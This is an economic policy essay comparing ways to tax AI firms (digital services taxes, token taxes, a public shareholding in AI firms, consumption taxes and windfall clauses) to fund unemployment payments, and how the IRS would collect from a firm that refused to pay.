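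Trump probably could not have imposed such tariffs at once. In February 2026 the Supreme Court had struck down the tariffs he introduced under emergency powers, and the law he used to replace them allows a tariff for only 150 days. A formal trade investigation takes longer but gives a president a firmer legal basis for tariffs, and in July the administration opened one into the EU.

The threats have had some effect. According to Wossnig, India dropped its levy on digital services and Italy agreed to reform its tax. Ventura (2026) reports in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* that Britain indicated in August that it might reconsider its digital services tax, after the Trump administration said its threat was "not a bluff". France, Spain and Austria have kept their taxes, and France has considered raising its rate.

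The dispute now centers on Costa's plan for an EU-wide levy. In late November the US State Department said it rejects any such tax. Spain, Denmark, Italy and France support the idea and Germany is open to it, while Ireland, Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands are reluctant (Kitson, 2026, *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, says the levy has "broad support" (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts*).

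A new EU tax needs the agreement of every member, so broad support is not enough. Ireland, where many American technology firms book their European profits, said on December 2 that it would oppose the levy. Its minister for European affairs said a tax is "self-defeating" if it harms businesses' ability to compete and employ people, according to Euronews' *EU budget talks* (2026). If the leaders include the levy in their budget deal this month, work on the law will resume in 2027.

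Digital taxes now raise so little that some governments, unsurprisingly, give in to tariff threats. Britain sells roughly £60 billion of goods a year to the United States. If a tariff cut those sales by 2%, exporters would lose about £1.2 billion in sales, which is more than Britain's digital tax raises.

The comparison would change if AI license fees grew as large as they do in the simulation. A levy that raised 3.7% of output would bring Britain about £110 billion a year at its current GDP, nearly twice the value of the goods it sells to the United States. Wossnig concludes that the case for putting up with retaliation becomes stronger as automation increases. But the US government would also have more to lose, and it could retaliate in ways other than tariffs, such as restricting exports of AI chips.

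### When a firm withdraws its service

A firm can also punish a country directly by switching off its service there, as happened in Canada. In June 2023 Canada passed the Online News Act, which required the largest platforms to pay news publishers whose work appeared on them. The law gave the firms a choice between paying and leaving, similar to the choice a tax would give them. The government expected Google to owe about C$172 million a year and Meta about C$62 million.

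Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada that August. Google threatened to remove news from its search results, then agreed to pay C$100 million a year. People kept using Facebook and Instagram, but a year into Meta's ban, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that the country's news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on the two platforms.

The two firms had different amounts to lose. Meta said that news made up less than 3% of what people saw on Facebook, while a search engine that cannot find news is a worse search engine. Both also had to think about other governments, which might copy Canada if it succeeded. A firm gains by withdrawing if:

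payment demanded + payments that other countries would then demand > profit lost by withdrawing

Meta had almost no profit at stake, but an AI developer would have to give up its whole business in the country. Suppose a developer has sales of £5 billion a year in Britain and running costs of £3 billion. A 3% levy on those sales would cost it £150 million a year, while leaving would cost it £2 billion a year in lost profit. Withdrawal would make sense only if it stopped other countries from imposing the same levy on about £62 billion of annual sales.

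A country that lost access to a model would have much more to lose than Canada did, because Canadians could still read the news on publishers' own websites. An insurer that has dismissed its claims staff and relies on a model cannot rehire them in a week, and neither can a government office that uses a model to process benefits. If losing the model reduced Britain's output by 1% for six months, the damage would be about £15 billion, or a hundred times what the levy raises in a year, so a government might give in even if it thought the developer was probably bluffing.

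The damage from a withdrawal depends on whether customers can replace the model. If several developers sell models of similar quality, the one that leaves loses its customers to the others. Open-weight models further weaken the threat to withdraw, since nobody can take back a model that a company has downloaded and runs on its own servers. Several leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their strongest models. Switching would still take time because companies would need to test the new model with their software. Some governments would also not want their offices to depend on a Chinese model.

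Local data centers help only if the country has the right to keep using a model and the developer cannot stop that model from running on them. Switching from one American developer to another would not restore service if the US government ordered all of them to suspend it.

A developer is more likely to hold back new models than to cut off old ones. In 2024 Meta kept some of its newest models out of the EU, citing regulation. Delaying a release costs a developer less than leaving and does not break its existing contracts, but it puts the country's companies at a disadvantage against foreign rivals.

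### What large markets can demand

An AI firm can build its next data center in another country, so the threat of leaving limits taxes on investment. That threat hardly limits a tax on sales, because the firm would not sell more in the United States if it stopped selling in Europe. Suppose a developer sells €20 billion of AI services a year in the EU and spends €12 billion supplying them. It has already paid to develop the model, so it is better off staying as long as the tax on those sales is below €8 billion.

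A large market is also harder to leave. A developer that gave up the EU would leave billions in revenue to its competitors, who could spend the money on better models. In a small country, complying with a new tax might cost more than the profit from selling there, so the developer would lose little by leaving. Experience with digital services taxes fits this argument, since the large platforms stayed in Britain, France and Italy and paid. The countries that gave up their taxes did so after pressure from Washington, not because the firms had left.

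The OECD has worked for years on a plan, called Pillar One, to give countries a share of the profit from companies that sell there, without a tax on revenue. Countries where the largest groups sell could tax a quarter of those groups' profit above 10% of revenue. For Nvidia's latest quarter, that would be about $13.4 billion. A country with 3% of Nvidia's sales could tax about $400 million of it. A 25% tax would raise $100 million a quarter, or about $7 a year for each adult in a country of Britain's size. The negotiations have not produced a final agreement.

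A progressive global corporate tax would go further by charging the most profitable companies a higher rate. Reuven Avi-Yonah, a co-author of the analysis of the Facebook ruling, has proposed an American version that exempts the normal return and taxes profit above it at steeply rising rates. In a global version, countries would calculate the tax on a group's worldwide profit and divide the proceeds.

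Suppose an AI firm earns $100 billion, of which $40 billion is normal return and $60 billion is rent. A tax of 25% on the first $20 billion of rent and 50% on the rest would raise $25 billion. If the proceeds were divided by sales, a country that buys 4% of the firm's services would receive $1 billion. The firm could not reduce the bill by booking its profit in Ireland, because only its total profit and the location of its customers would count.

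Dividing the money by sales favors rich countries, which buy the most AI. A poor country whose call centers lose their business to AI might buy very little of it and so receive almost nothing. Dividing the money by population would help such countries more, but rich ones would have less reason to join. Governments would also have to agree on which country a sale belongs to when, for example, a bank buys AI in New York and its staff use it in offices around the world.

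The United States would have to share tax on its most profitable companies with everyone else, and it has just won an exemption from rules that set a flat 15% minimum tax. A large market such as the EU could act without American consent by making the tax a condition of selling there. AI firms would then pay tax twice on some of their profit unless the United States gave them credit for the foreign tax, and the EU could expect the same tariff threats it now faces over a 3% levy.

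## Taxes and public shareholdings that do not depend on reported profit

Digital services taxes apply to revenue because a company can shrink its reported profit more easily than its sales. American lawmakers have proposed taxes on AI firms' sales, computing power and shares for similar reasons. These taxes could also reach OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which owe no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable, as Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI*.

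Suppose a developer sells $20 billion of AI services a year, spends $21 billion, and has a market value of $500 billion because investors expect profits later. A 21% profit tax would raise nothing. A 3% tax on sales would raise $600 million, which the developer would have to borrow or recover from its customers. A law requiring the developer to give the state half of its shares would provide stock worth up to $250 billion, but no cash.

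### Taxing tokens

AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers bill many customers by the token. In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose taxing these bills. At a 10% rate, a developer that charges $1 owes the government 10 cents. The customer's country collects the tax, so the developer can't reduce it by moving its servers or booking its profit elsewhere.

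A 10% charge on Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion a quarter would raise $6.8 billion a year if customers kept buying as much. That would fund the universal dole for about 18 hours, or a dole limited to 30 million adults without work for about a week. Charging OpenAI as well would bring the total to $10.8 billion a year. For a 10% charge to fund the narrower dole, taxed AI sales would have to reach $3.6 trillion a year. To fund the universal dole, they would have to reach $32.4 trillion, which is nearly as much as current GDP.

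The same tax would take two thirds of Anthropic's 15% adjusted operating margin if the company did not raise its prices. Its competitors would owe the tax too, so customers would probably pay much of it.

A tax office can check a tax charged as a percentage of the price much as it checks a sales tax, by comparing the developer's invoices with its customers' records. It needs a count of tokens if the tax is a fixed amount per token, or if the developer sells AI as part of a larger product. For example, a software company might charge $30 a month for an office package and say that only $1 is for the AI assistant. The tax office could use the number of tokens the assistant processes to help judge whether $1 is plausible.

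Developers have several ways to falsify the token count. The same text can be divided into tokens in different ways, and models often produce reasoning that the customer never sees. A developer could also secretly run a cheaper model than it claims. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud company that runs the model to check the count against its own records. If that fails, the developer would pay tax on the average number of tokens for that type of model. This borrows from Norway, which taxes oil at an official "norm" price instead of the price companies report. As a last resort, outside auditors would examine how the model generates its output.

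Irwin and colleagues concede that researchers have not yet worked out how to do the first two checks, so for now every audit would need inside access to the model, which developers resist because it could expose their trade secrets. The plan also works poorly when one company owns both the model and the data center, as Google does, because the company would be checking itself.

Customers can avoid the tax by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own chips, since no developer bills them for it. If a company pays a developer $10 million a year and could do the same work on its own chips for $10.5 million, a 10% tax makes switching cheaper. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, and hardware that can report how its owner uses it. Neither exists on the scale the tax would need.

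They would also exempt AI that businesses use to produce other goods and services. If businesses bought four fifths of Anthropic's tokens, the exemption would cut the yield from $6.8 billion to about $1.4 billion. It would also weaken the paper's argument that a token tax would stop the tax system from favoring machines over workers, because an employer choosing between a clerk and an AI system would pay payroll tax on the clerk and no token tax on the AI.

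### A token tax tied to unemployment

A bill in Congress would tax business use too. In August 2026 Greg Casar and two other House Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which would charge large AI companies either 2% of the value of the tokens they process or 3% of their revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates, whichever is higher. Those rates apply when unemployment is 5% or less and rise when it is higher, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

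The 3% charge on revenue is higher if customers pay roughly what the tokens are worth, but the token charge can be higher if a company gives AI away. For example, a company that earns $5 billion from AI but processes tokens worth $10 billion would owe $200 million on the tokens instead of $150 million on the revenue. In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, Casar said that taxing the higher amount would also stop companies from "gaming the system by rapidly changing the definition of a token."

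The unemployment trigger would raise more money when more people need help. PRIA's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, says the trigger uses U-4, an unemployment measure that includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there are no jobs for them. But unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions, so the tax would go up even if AI had not caused the layoffs. U-4 also does not count a worker who loses a $60,000 job to AI and takes one that pays $30,000.

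A company that runs an open-weight model itself would owe the tax if it uses the model to cut workforce costs, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). This closes part of the gap in the plan by Irwin and colleagues, but the tax office would have to determine why a company employs fewer people. An insurer that installs a model and does not replace retiring claims staff could say it was losing business anyway.

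The revenue would pay for jobs in areas such as child care, housing and infrastructure, not for a dole. At the starting rate of 3%, Anthropic and OpenAI would owe about $3.2 billion a year on their current revenue, a thousandth of the cost of the universal dole. If each job cost $60,000 a year, that would pay for 54,000 jobs. Other companies that sell AI would add to the revenue. But Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings expect a specific tax on AI to do far less than its supporters hope.

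### Collecting a tax in shares

A firm without profit or spare cash can still pay a tax in shares, because it can issue new ones. In June 2026 U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would give the public a 50% stake in every large AI firm through such a tax. The bill covers companies with yearly receipts above $200 million from AI data centers, chips and other computing equipment, large AI models, or advanced robots.

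A company with a billion shares would issue another billion to a government fund. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. The fund would receive every class of share in proportion, so founders could not give it only non-voting shares.

With a stake of this size, deductions only slightly reduce the state's total claim on an AI firm's profit. If the firm pays the full 21% corporate tax, the state also owns half of the remaining 79%, for a total of 60.5% of the profit. If deductions cut the firm's tax to 4.9%, the state still has a claim on about 52%. Profit shifting does not remove the state's claim as a shareholder either, because shares in the parent company include a claim on the profit of its foreign subsidiaries.

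Firms would have to pay Sanders's tax again whenever they issued shares, although he calls it a one-time tax. Suppose private investors and the fund each own half of a firm worth $1 trillion, and the firm sells $10 billion of new shares to private investors to build a data center worth $10 billion. The fund must still own half of the firm, so its stake rises by $5 billion although it contributed nothing. The private investors' stake also rises by only $5 billion, even though they put in $10 billion. The firm could avoid this charge by borrowing the money, and could avoid a similar charge on shares issued to employees by paying the employees in cash instead.

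The $200 million threshold also gives firms just below it a reason to turn customers away. If a start-up worth $5 billion increased its AI sales from $195 million to $201 million, its owners would lose about $2.5 billion.

The bill would make it harder for AI firms to reincorporate abroad. American law ignores such a move above a certain ownership threshold, which the bill would lower from 80% to just over 50% for these firms. But it would be much harder to collect shares from a company founded abroad.

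The bill would also require companies to separate their AI business from their other businesses within 90 days. Amazon could then no longer use the cost of AI servers to reduce the tax on profit from its shops. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) doubts that a large technology company can distinguish the two. Google's search engine, for example, uses AI throughout.

A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares and choose directors. With half the votes, it could block any decision that needs a majority. The directors it chose could promote worker welfare, public safety and other goals "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company". Pursuing those goals could protect jobs, but it could also reduce the profit available for a dole.

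It is uncertain whether Congress may collect a tax in shares. Sanders based the bill on a proposal by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The precedent supports payment in kind, but unlike voting shares, the shells gave Maryland no vote in the businesses that paid the tax.

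Opponents could argue that the bill takes private property without the compensation the Constitution requires. They could also call it a direct tax on property, which Congress would have to divide among the states by population. The bill describes the tax as an excise on AI activity, but a firm with $201 million of AI sales and a firm with $100 billion would both give up half their shares.

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, raises a different objection in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. A government that owns half of an AI firm also regulates it, buys from it and may have to prosecute it. If the dole depended on the firm's share price, the government would have a reason to treat the firm leniently.

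### Turning shares into monthly payments

Sanders expects the fund to hold $7 trillion of shares, according to his press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's value each year. That is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each person in the country, and is nearly enough to pay $1,000 a month to 30 million adults without work. But Congress would have to approve the spending each year, and could use the money for health care, education or housing instead.

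The shares produce cash only if the companies pay dividends or the fund sells some of them. Sanders said the money would come from dividends, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. Other shareholders would receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total. The latest yearly profits given earlier for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Tesla, Microsoft and Nvidia total about $677 billion, and much of that comes from businesses outside AI. If the companies paid out 1% of their market value, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $17 a month per person.

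Companies can also return cash by buying back their own shares, which pays no cash to a shareholder who does not sell. If the fund kept all its shares, private investors could sell theirs for cash while the fund's percentage of the company rose.

Selling shares would let the state spend before the expected profits arrive, but the share price would collapse if investors stopped expecting those profits. Axios reads the bill as a ban on sales, while Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect the fund to sell regularly. The bill's text bars only payments that "require" a sale. If the shares rose by 8% a year and paid no dividends, the fund could sell 5% of them for $350 billion in the first year and still end it with $7.2 trillion. If the shares fell by 40%, selling 5% would raise $210 billion.

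The public wealth fund that OpenAI proposed in April 2026 would spread this risk. According to a summary on the website Corsummit, the fund would buy a mix of long-term assets, including shares in AI firms and other businesses. OpenAI has not said how much AI companies would contribute, and describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). In August it announced grants to 14 independent projects that build on its proposals (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026).

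Norway's oil fund shows how large such a fund has to be. It is worth roughly $2 trillion, or about $360,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people. The government aims to spend about 3% of it a year, the return it expects after inflation, so that the fund keeps its value. That is about $890 a month per person, though Norway spends the money through its ordinary budget instead of sending out checks. At the same 3%, an American fund would need $12 trillion to pay for the narrow dole and $108 trillion for the universal one.

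Alaska does send residents checks from a permanent fund. Its constitution puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the fund and protects the principal. State law lets legislators spend about 5% of the fund's average value each year, and they decide how much of this goes to dividends. Sanders's bill lists dividends of $3,284 per person in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. These payments vary too much for a household to plan its rent around them, and the 2025 dividend works out at about $83 a month.

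Sanders cites both funds as models, but Reason (2026) points out that their money came from oil and gas. DeHaven adds that the governments already owned or controlled those resources. Sanders argues in the bill that AI is a public resource too, because developers trained it on humanity's books, songs and conversations. That is an argument for paying the public something, but it does not justify giving the public half of a chipmaker.

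Another difference is that Norway can tax oil companies' profits at 78% because nobody can drill for Norwegian oil anywhere else, while an AI developer may be able to earn much of its economic rent from another country. Both oil funds also own a wide range of assets that they can sell, whereas Sanders's fund would hold shares in a single industry.

### Taxing what people buy

A consumption tax would reach AI profits when their owners spend them. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect it to become the main source of revenue if AI shrinks labor income while people still do most of the consuming. They calculate the most that a tax on labor could raise:

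largest labor tax revenue as a share of GDP = L / (1 + εL)

L is labor's share of income, and ε measures how strongly people reduce their work when tax lowers their pay. If ε is 0.5 and labor receives half of income, the limit is 40% of GDP. If labor receives a tenth, the limit is 9.5%, less than the 9.8% that the universal dole costs. Reaching that limit would take a tax rate of 95%.

A consumption tax does not reduce the reward for saving. With a tax of 25%, a person with $100,000 can buy goods worth $80,000 before tax. If they instead invest the money at 5% for a year, they have $105,000 and can buy goods worth $84,000, which is 5% more. A 20% tax on investment income would leave them with $104,000, a return of 4%.

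A new consumption tax is in effect a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. AI founders would pay it on what they spend from fortunes they have already made, even if they borrow against their shares instead of selling them. Retired people would also pay it when they spend savings from wages that the state has already taxed.

This tax could raise enough for a universal dole. Korinek and Lockwood put consumption at about two thirds of income, so a 14.7% tax on all consumption would raise 9.8% of GDP. People on the dole would pay the tax too, so their $1,000 would buy only $872 worth of goods. Restoring its buying power would require raising the payment to $1,172 and the tax to 17.2%. An adult would then gain overall unless they bought goods and services costing more than about $82,000 a year before the tax was added. If the law exempted half of all consumption, the rate would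 have to be much higher.

Most rich countries have such a tax, called a value-added tax (VAT), although the United States has no national one. Suppose the rate is 20% and a bakery buys $100 of AI services, paying $20 of VAT on them. It then sells $1,000 of bread and charges its customers $200 of VAT. It subtracts the $20 it paid and sends the state the remaining $180. The state receives $200 in all, and the AI services cost the bakery no more than they would without the tax.

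AI firms can't reduce a consumption tax through deductions or profit shifting, because their customers and owners bear it when they buy things. But owners can delay the tax by delaying their spending. A founder who earns $10 billion and spends $50 million pays tax only on the $50 million, and may later move abroad and spend the rest there. The problem is larger for a country that imports AI, because the owners of American developers do most of their spending in the United States.

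A token tax on households is a narrow consumption tax, and Korinek and Lockwood accept it as one. Lockwood told Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* that the tax could raise a lot of revenue if earnings plummet while consumer spending stays high. A critic in the same article would rather extend VAT to digital services it does not now cover. That would avoid having to define AI, and total consumption is a far larger tax base than AI subscriptions.

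### Taxing computing power and AI systems

Some proposals tax the equipment instead of the service. Andrea Salinas, a Democratic congresswoman from Oregon, wants to charge larger data centers one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Leddy reports that she expects this to raise $1.76 billion a year. If sales did not fall and every sale were taxable, a 10% tax on Nvidia's data center sales would raise about $43 billion a year at the latest quarter's rate, four times as much as the same tax on Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue.

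Korinek and Lockwood object to taxing computing power that businesses use in production. Suppose a company can do a job with AI for $100 or pay a clerk $105. A 10% tax raises the price of the AI to $110, so the company hires the clerk. The job then costs $5 more than it would without the tax, and the state collects no AI tax on it. Casar would count the clerk's job as a benefit, since his bill is partly meant to prevent layoffs.

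Existing payroll taxes can lead a company to choose AI even when a worker would do the job for less. Suppose the clerk would do the job for $95 and the AI costs $100, but the employer's payroll tax raises the cost of the clerk to $102. The company then chooses the AI. A 3% tax on the AI would correct this, and so would a lower payroll tax. Korinek and Lockwood also mention that a tax on machines that replace workers might encourage companies to develop tools that help workers instead. They expect this effect to fade once AI has made most labor worth little.

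Their view of taxing capital changes if AI systems eventually run most of the economy and reinvest what they earn. No person spends that money, so a consumption tax would miss it. Korinek and Lockwood model a single AI system that owns all capital, uses some of its output for its own goals and reinvests the rest. The government takes a share of the capital each year for people to live on, much as a forester cuts part of a growing forest. In the simplest version:

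best yearly tax rate on AI capital = 1 − β

Here β is the value people place on consumption next year relative to consumption now. If β is 0.96, the best rate is 4%. Suppose AI systems own $100 trillion of capital that would grow by 20% a year without the tax. A 4% tax raises $4.8 trillion in the first year and reduces the capital's growth to about 15% a year. A 10% tax raises $12 trillion in the first year but reduces growth to 8%, so after about 14 years the 4% tax raises more each year.

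The result depends on how willing people are to wait. With a more realistic assumption about their patience, the best rate in the same example is about 11%. Either tax would pay for the universal dole at its present cost, but the model assumes the AI system hands over whatever the government demands.

### Promises to share profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI firms promise in advance to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. For example, a firm might promise 20% of any profit above 1% of world output, or roughly $1.2 trillion today. Nvidia, which earns about $261 billion a year, would owe nothing. A firm might make this promise early because it costs little while huge profits are unlikely, but no leading AI firm appears to have done so.

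OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. In 2019 it capped its investors' returns and said that anything above the cap would go to its nonprofit parent. When it restructured in 2025, it dropped the cap and gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, ordinary shares instead. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) reports that the foundation appoints the company's whole board and that California's attorney general has some oversight. An attorney general can go to court if a charity misuses its assets, but the foundation does not owe the public a dole, so nobody could sue it for one.

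A firm can usually withdraw a promise that it has only announced publicly. It could bind itself by signing a contract with a charity that has the right to sue, but the two could still agree to change the terms. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a contract term under which Microsoft would have lost commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence. The term appears to have ended in April 2026, before anyone had enforced it.

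President Trump and Altman have discussed a voluntary arrangement for giving the public shares in AI firms. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect this to produce non-voting shares, or revenue-sharing contracts that a later administration could cancel. They also warn that firms might offer shares in return for weaker regulation. A voluntary deal would avoid the constitutional dispute over Sanders's bill, but firms would have little reason to offer half their shares.

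### How the instruments compare

The consumption tax is the hardest for AI firms to escape, mainly because most of the money would come from other people. The token tax and the shareholding target AI firms more directly, but the first raises too little at present and the second may produce no cash for years. The table rates how well each instrument would withstand the ways in which firms can reduce or avoid payment:

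| Instrument | Deductions | Profit shifting | Relocation | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit tax | Poor | Poor | Fair: existing data centers stay, but the next one can go abroad | Fair: the state can pursue assets within its reach |
| Token tax | Good: it applies to sales | Good if the customer's location decides who collects it | Fair: moving servers does not help, but customers can run their own models | Fair: a few firms owe most of it |
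| Tax on chips or data center electricity | Good | Good | Poor: firms can build elsewhere | Good for electricity if the utility adds it to the bill |
| Public shareholding | Good: the stake stays the same | Good: the stake includes foreign profit | Fair: new firms can start abroad | Fair: the firm must issue the shares and later pay dividends |
| Consumption tax | Good | Good | Good, except when owners spend abroad | Good: millions of sellers collect it |
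| Tax on AI systems' capital | Good | Fair: ownership may be hard to trace | Poor | Unknown |
| Windfall clause | Poor unless the contract sets its own definition of profit | Good if it counts worldwide profit | Fair: it depends on which courts can enforce it | Poor |

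## What happens if an AI firm refuses to pay a tax it owes

An AI firm that openly refused to pay a final federal tax bill could delay collection, but it would probably still lose the money, plus interest and penalties. The deductions and court challenges described earlier are lawful and do not count as refusal. A firm refuses only if it has the money and still does not pay after any dispute is over.

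There is no well-known case of a large listed American company refusing to pay a tax it owed. Companies that leave federal taxes unpaid have usually run short of cash.

The closest example from a technology firm is the fine of 7.2 billion rubles, about $98 million, that a Moscow court imposed on Google in December 2021 for failing to remove banned content. The authorities seized the bank account of Google's Russian subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy in 2022. Google kept its free services running in Russia, but it had already stopped selling advertising and had little business left there to lose. An American AI firm has far more money and customers within reach of the US government than Google had within reach of Russia's.

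### How the IRS collects an unpaid bill

Suppose an AI developer has lost its last appeal and owes $4 billion in tax. It has $3 billion in American bank accounts. Its American customers, including a cloud company that resells its models, pay it $2 billion a month and owe it about $2 billion at any one time.

The IRS first assesses the tax, which means it formally records the debt. It then has 60 days to send the firm a demand for payment, according to Casemine's *26 U.S.C. § 6303*. If the firm ignores the demand, the IRS can seize its property by a levy. The table counts the days from the demand and assumes that the IRS acts as soon as the law allows:

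| Day | What happens | Section of the tax code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The IRS demands $4 billion | 6303 |
| 10 | The IRS gains the power to levy and sends a 30-day warning | 6331 |
| 40 | The IRS serves levies on the firm's banks and customers | 6331 |
| 61 | The banks hand over the firm's $3 billion | 6332 |

Banks must wait 21 days before they surrender the money, according to BankersOnline's *IRS Levy Payment After 21 Days Code Details* (2019). Customers pay the IRS instead of the developer when their bills fall due. The money held by the banks and owed by the customers totals $5 billion, enough to cover the tax bill and the charges added to it.

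If the developer empties its bank accounts first, the IRS can still collect from its customers. A levy takes only what a customer owes the developer on the day the levy arrives, but govinfo's *Internal Revenue Code* lets the IRS levy again as often as necessary. At $2 billion a month, the IRS would need two or three rounds of levies. It would get nothing from customers who had paid a year in advance, since they would owe the developer nothing.

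Customers have good reason to comply with a levy. Under section 6332, a customer that ignores one becomes liable for the amount it should have handed over and may owe a penalty of 50% of that amount. Paying the IRS also reduces what the customer owes the developer by the same amount. The developer could cut off customers who complied, but it would then lose the income it needs to operate.

The IRS also gains a lien, a legal claim on everything the firm owns, under section 6321. A lien doesn't itself take any money, but once the IRS files a public notice of it, the government's claim generally ranks ahead of later lenders' claims. The IRS must release the lien within 30 days of full payment, according to PolicyRisk.

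The firm can lawfully delay collection. It can ask for a hearing before the first levy and appeal the result to the Tax Court, which could add a year or more. It generally can't use these steps to reargue a tax bill that a court has already decided. The IRS also cannot levy while it considers the firm's offer to settle for less or pay in installments.

Delaying payment is expensive, however. If the IRS's normal interest rate is 7%, a large company generally pays 9%, or about $380 million in the first year on a $4 billion bill. The late-payment penalty starts at 0.5% of the bill a month and rises to 1% after the IRS warns of a levy, which adds about $460 million. Together, interest and the penalty come to 21% of the bill in the first year. A company still disputing its bill in the Tax Court normally avoids the penalty, which starts only after the IRS demands payment.

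If the IRS believes the money is about to disappear, it can levy on a final bill without waiting the 10 or 30 days. When delay would put collection at risk, section 6861 in govinfo's *Internal Revenue Code* requires the IRS to assess a disputed bill immediately, even if the Tax Court has not yet ruled. Section 6862 gives it a similar power over most other taxes, which would probably include a token tax.

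This power has safeguards. The IRS's chief counsel or a delegate must approve its use in writing, according to OpenJurist. The IRS needs evidence that the firm is hiding its assets, moving them out of reach, preparing to leave, or close to insolvency, and a press release criticizing the tax would not be enough. The IRS must also tell the firm within five days what information it relied on. The firm can ask a court to review the decision, or stop collection by posting a bond for the full amount.

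Executives would also face criminal charges if they hid the firm's money. Willfully failing to pay a tax is a misdemeanor under section 7203, punishable by up to a year in prison. Willful evasion is a felony under section 7201, punishable by up to five years, and requires a further act such as lying to the IRS or concealing assets. A finance chief who told customers to pay a foreign affiliate so that the IRS could not collect would risk the felony charge.

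An open refusal would damage a dole less than a long court case would. If one of the five firms in the earlier example stopped paying its share of the $360 billion dole, the government would be short $6 billion a month. It would have to borrow $12 billion if the IRS took two months to collect, or $84 billion if a hearing and appeal added a year. The government would recover either sum with interest.

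Other countries would find it harder to collect tax from an American AI firm, because American courts traditionally do not enforce foreign tax bills, although a few treaties provide for help with collection. Britain's tax office could pursue the firm's British bank accounts and the money that British customers owe the firm, but little else.

### Who would press the firm to pay

Lenders might react before the IRS had seized anything. Loan agreements commonly let a lender demand immediate repayment if the borrower leaves a large tax bill unpaid. If the developer has borrowed $20 billion on such terms, refusing to pay $4 billion in tax could leave it owing $24 billion immediately. New lenders would be unwilling to lend because the government's lien would rank ahead of their claims.

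Most AI developers also depend on cloud companies, from which they rent much of their computing power. A cloud company that doubts it will be paid can ask for money in advance, which a developer whose bank accounts are under levy may be unable to provide. Without computing power, the developer cannot run its models, and its customers would move to a competitor.

The developer's auditors would insist that its accounts show the tax, interest and penalties as debts. They would also have to consider whether the company could stay in business for another year, and a public warning doubting that it could would alarm investors. If the developer is worth $500 billion, a 1% fall in its share price would cost shareholders $5 billion, which is more than the tax bill.

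A firm close to failing has less to lose. If it files for bankruptcy, the levies stop automatically. Recent income taxes rank ahead of ordinary unsecured debts, but a court can let the firm pay them over about five years. A judge could dismiss the filing if a healthy company made it only to delay its taxes. The IRS is therefore most likely to lose money if the AI boom ends and a developer cannot pay.

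### Stronger measures

If levies on cash are not enough, the government can ask a court to order the sale of the firm's property or to appoint a receiver to run the firm. The law covers intangible property, so in principle the government could sell the firm's patents, its shares in foreign subsidiaries, or its model weights. Selling them would be a poor way to raise money if the firm were worth far more as a working business. A court could also order executives to bring money back from abroad, and the president could try to stop the firm from leaving the country.

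Many AI firms also sell to the government. If one owes tax, the IRS can keep 100% of what federal agencies owe the firm until it releases the levy. Federal agencies also generally cannot sign new contracts with a corporation that has a final, unpaid federal tax debt. These measures may matter little to a large developer. Anthropic's main contract with the Defense Department was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about 0.15% of the company's revenue at its latest quarterly rate.

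### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

That contract led to the most serious confrontation so far between the US government and an AI developer. The dispute was about how the military could use Claude rather than tax, but it tested how much each side could hurt the other.

In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop all its limits on military use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

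On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct industrial production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits on use. The court later pointed out that these threats conflicted, because the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

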